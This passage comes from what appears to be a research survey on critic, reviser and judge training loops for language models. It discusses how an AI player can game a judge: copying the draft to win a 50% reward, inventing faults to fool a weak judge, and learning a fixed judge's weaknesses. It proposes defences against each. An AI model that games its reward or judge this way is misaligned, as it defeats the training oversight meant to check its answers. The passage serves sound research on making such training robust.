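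Formenti and colleagues also considered rewarding the Follower when the average prediction was close to 50%. This objective identified errors better than disagreement did, but the Follower could get the highest reward by copying the draft, since these preference models always predict 50% for two identical answers. Copying gets no reward under the disagreement objective.

As the earlier comparison showed, the Leader trained this way still did about as well as the preference game's Leader.

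### Attack and revision in one training loop

A single training loop could use both moves. The model would write a draft, a critic would attack it, and a reviser would use the critique to write a new answer. The judge would then compare the draft with the revision. None of these studies tests the whole loop, but their results suggest how to build it.

The critic should attack the revision as well as the draft. Otherwise the revision reaches the judge unchallenged, and the judge may mistake a more confident tone for an improvement. If the critic is trained to win, the drafter also needs a chance to reply, because invented faults easily fool a weak judge. On questions with an answer key, a developer could use the revision to check the critic, so that fooling the judge earns it no reward. The developer would reward the critic when following its advice turns a wrong answer into a right one, and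 penalise it when the advice makes a right answer wrong.

The judge also needs to change during training, since the other players can learn a fixed judge's weaknesses over time. Developers could search for disagreement to choose which drafts and revisions people should label, then retrain the judge on those labels. Cai and colleagues describe APO, an existing method that trains the reward model and the language model against each other because fixed preference data stop matching the language model's answers as they change.

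Attacking the draft helps the judge most when the draft has a fault the judge can verify, such as a false claim in a one-line summary. It helps much less in deciding whether a reader wanted one line or a full page, because either summary may be free of errors. If the reader wanted a full page, a reviser can write it, while a critic can only argue that one line is too short.
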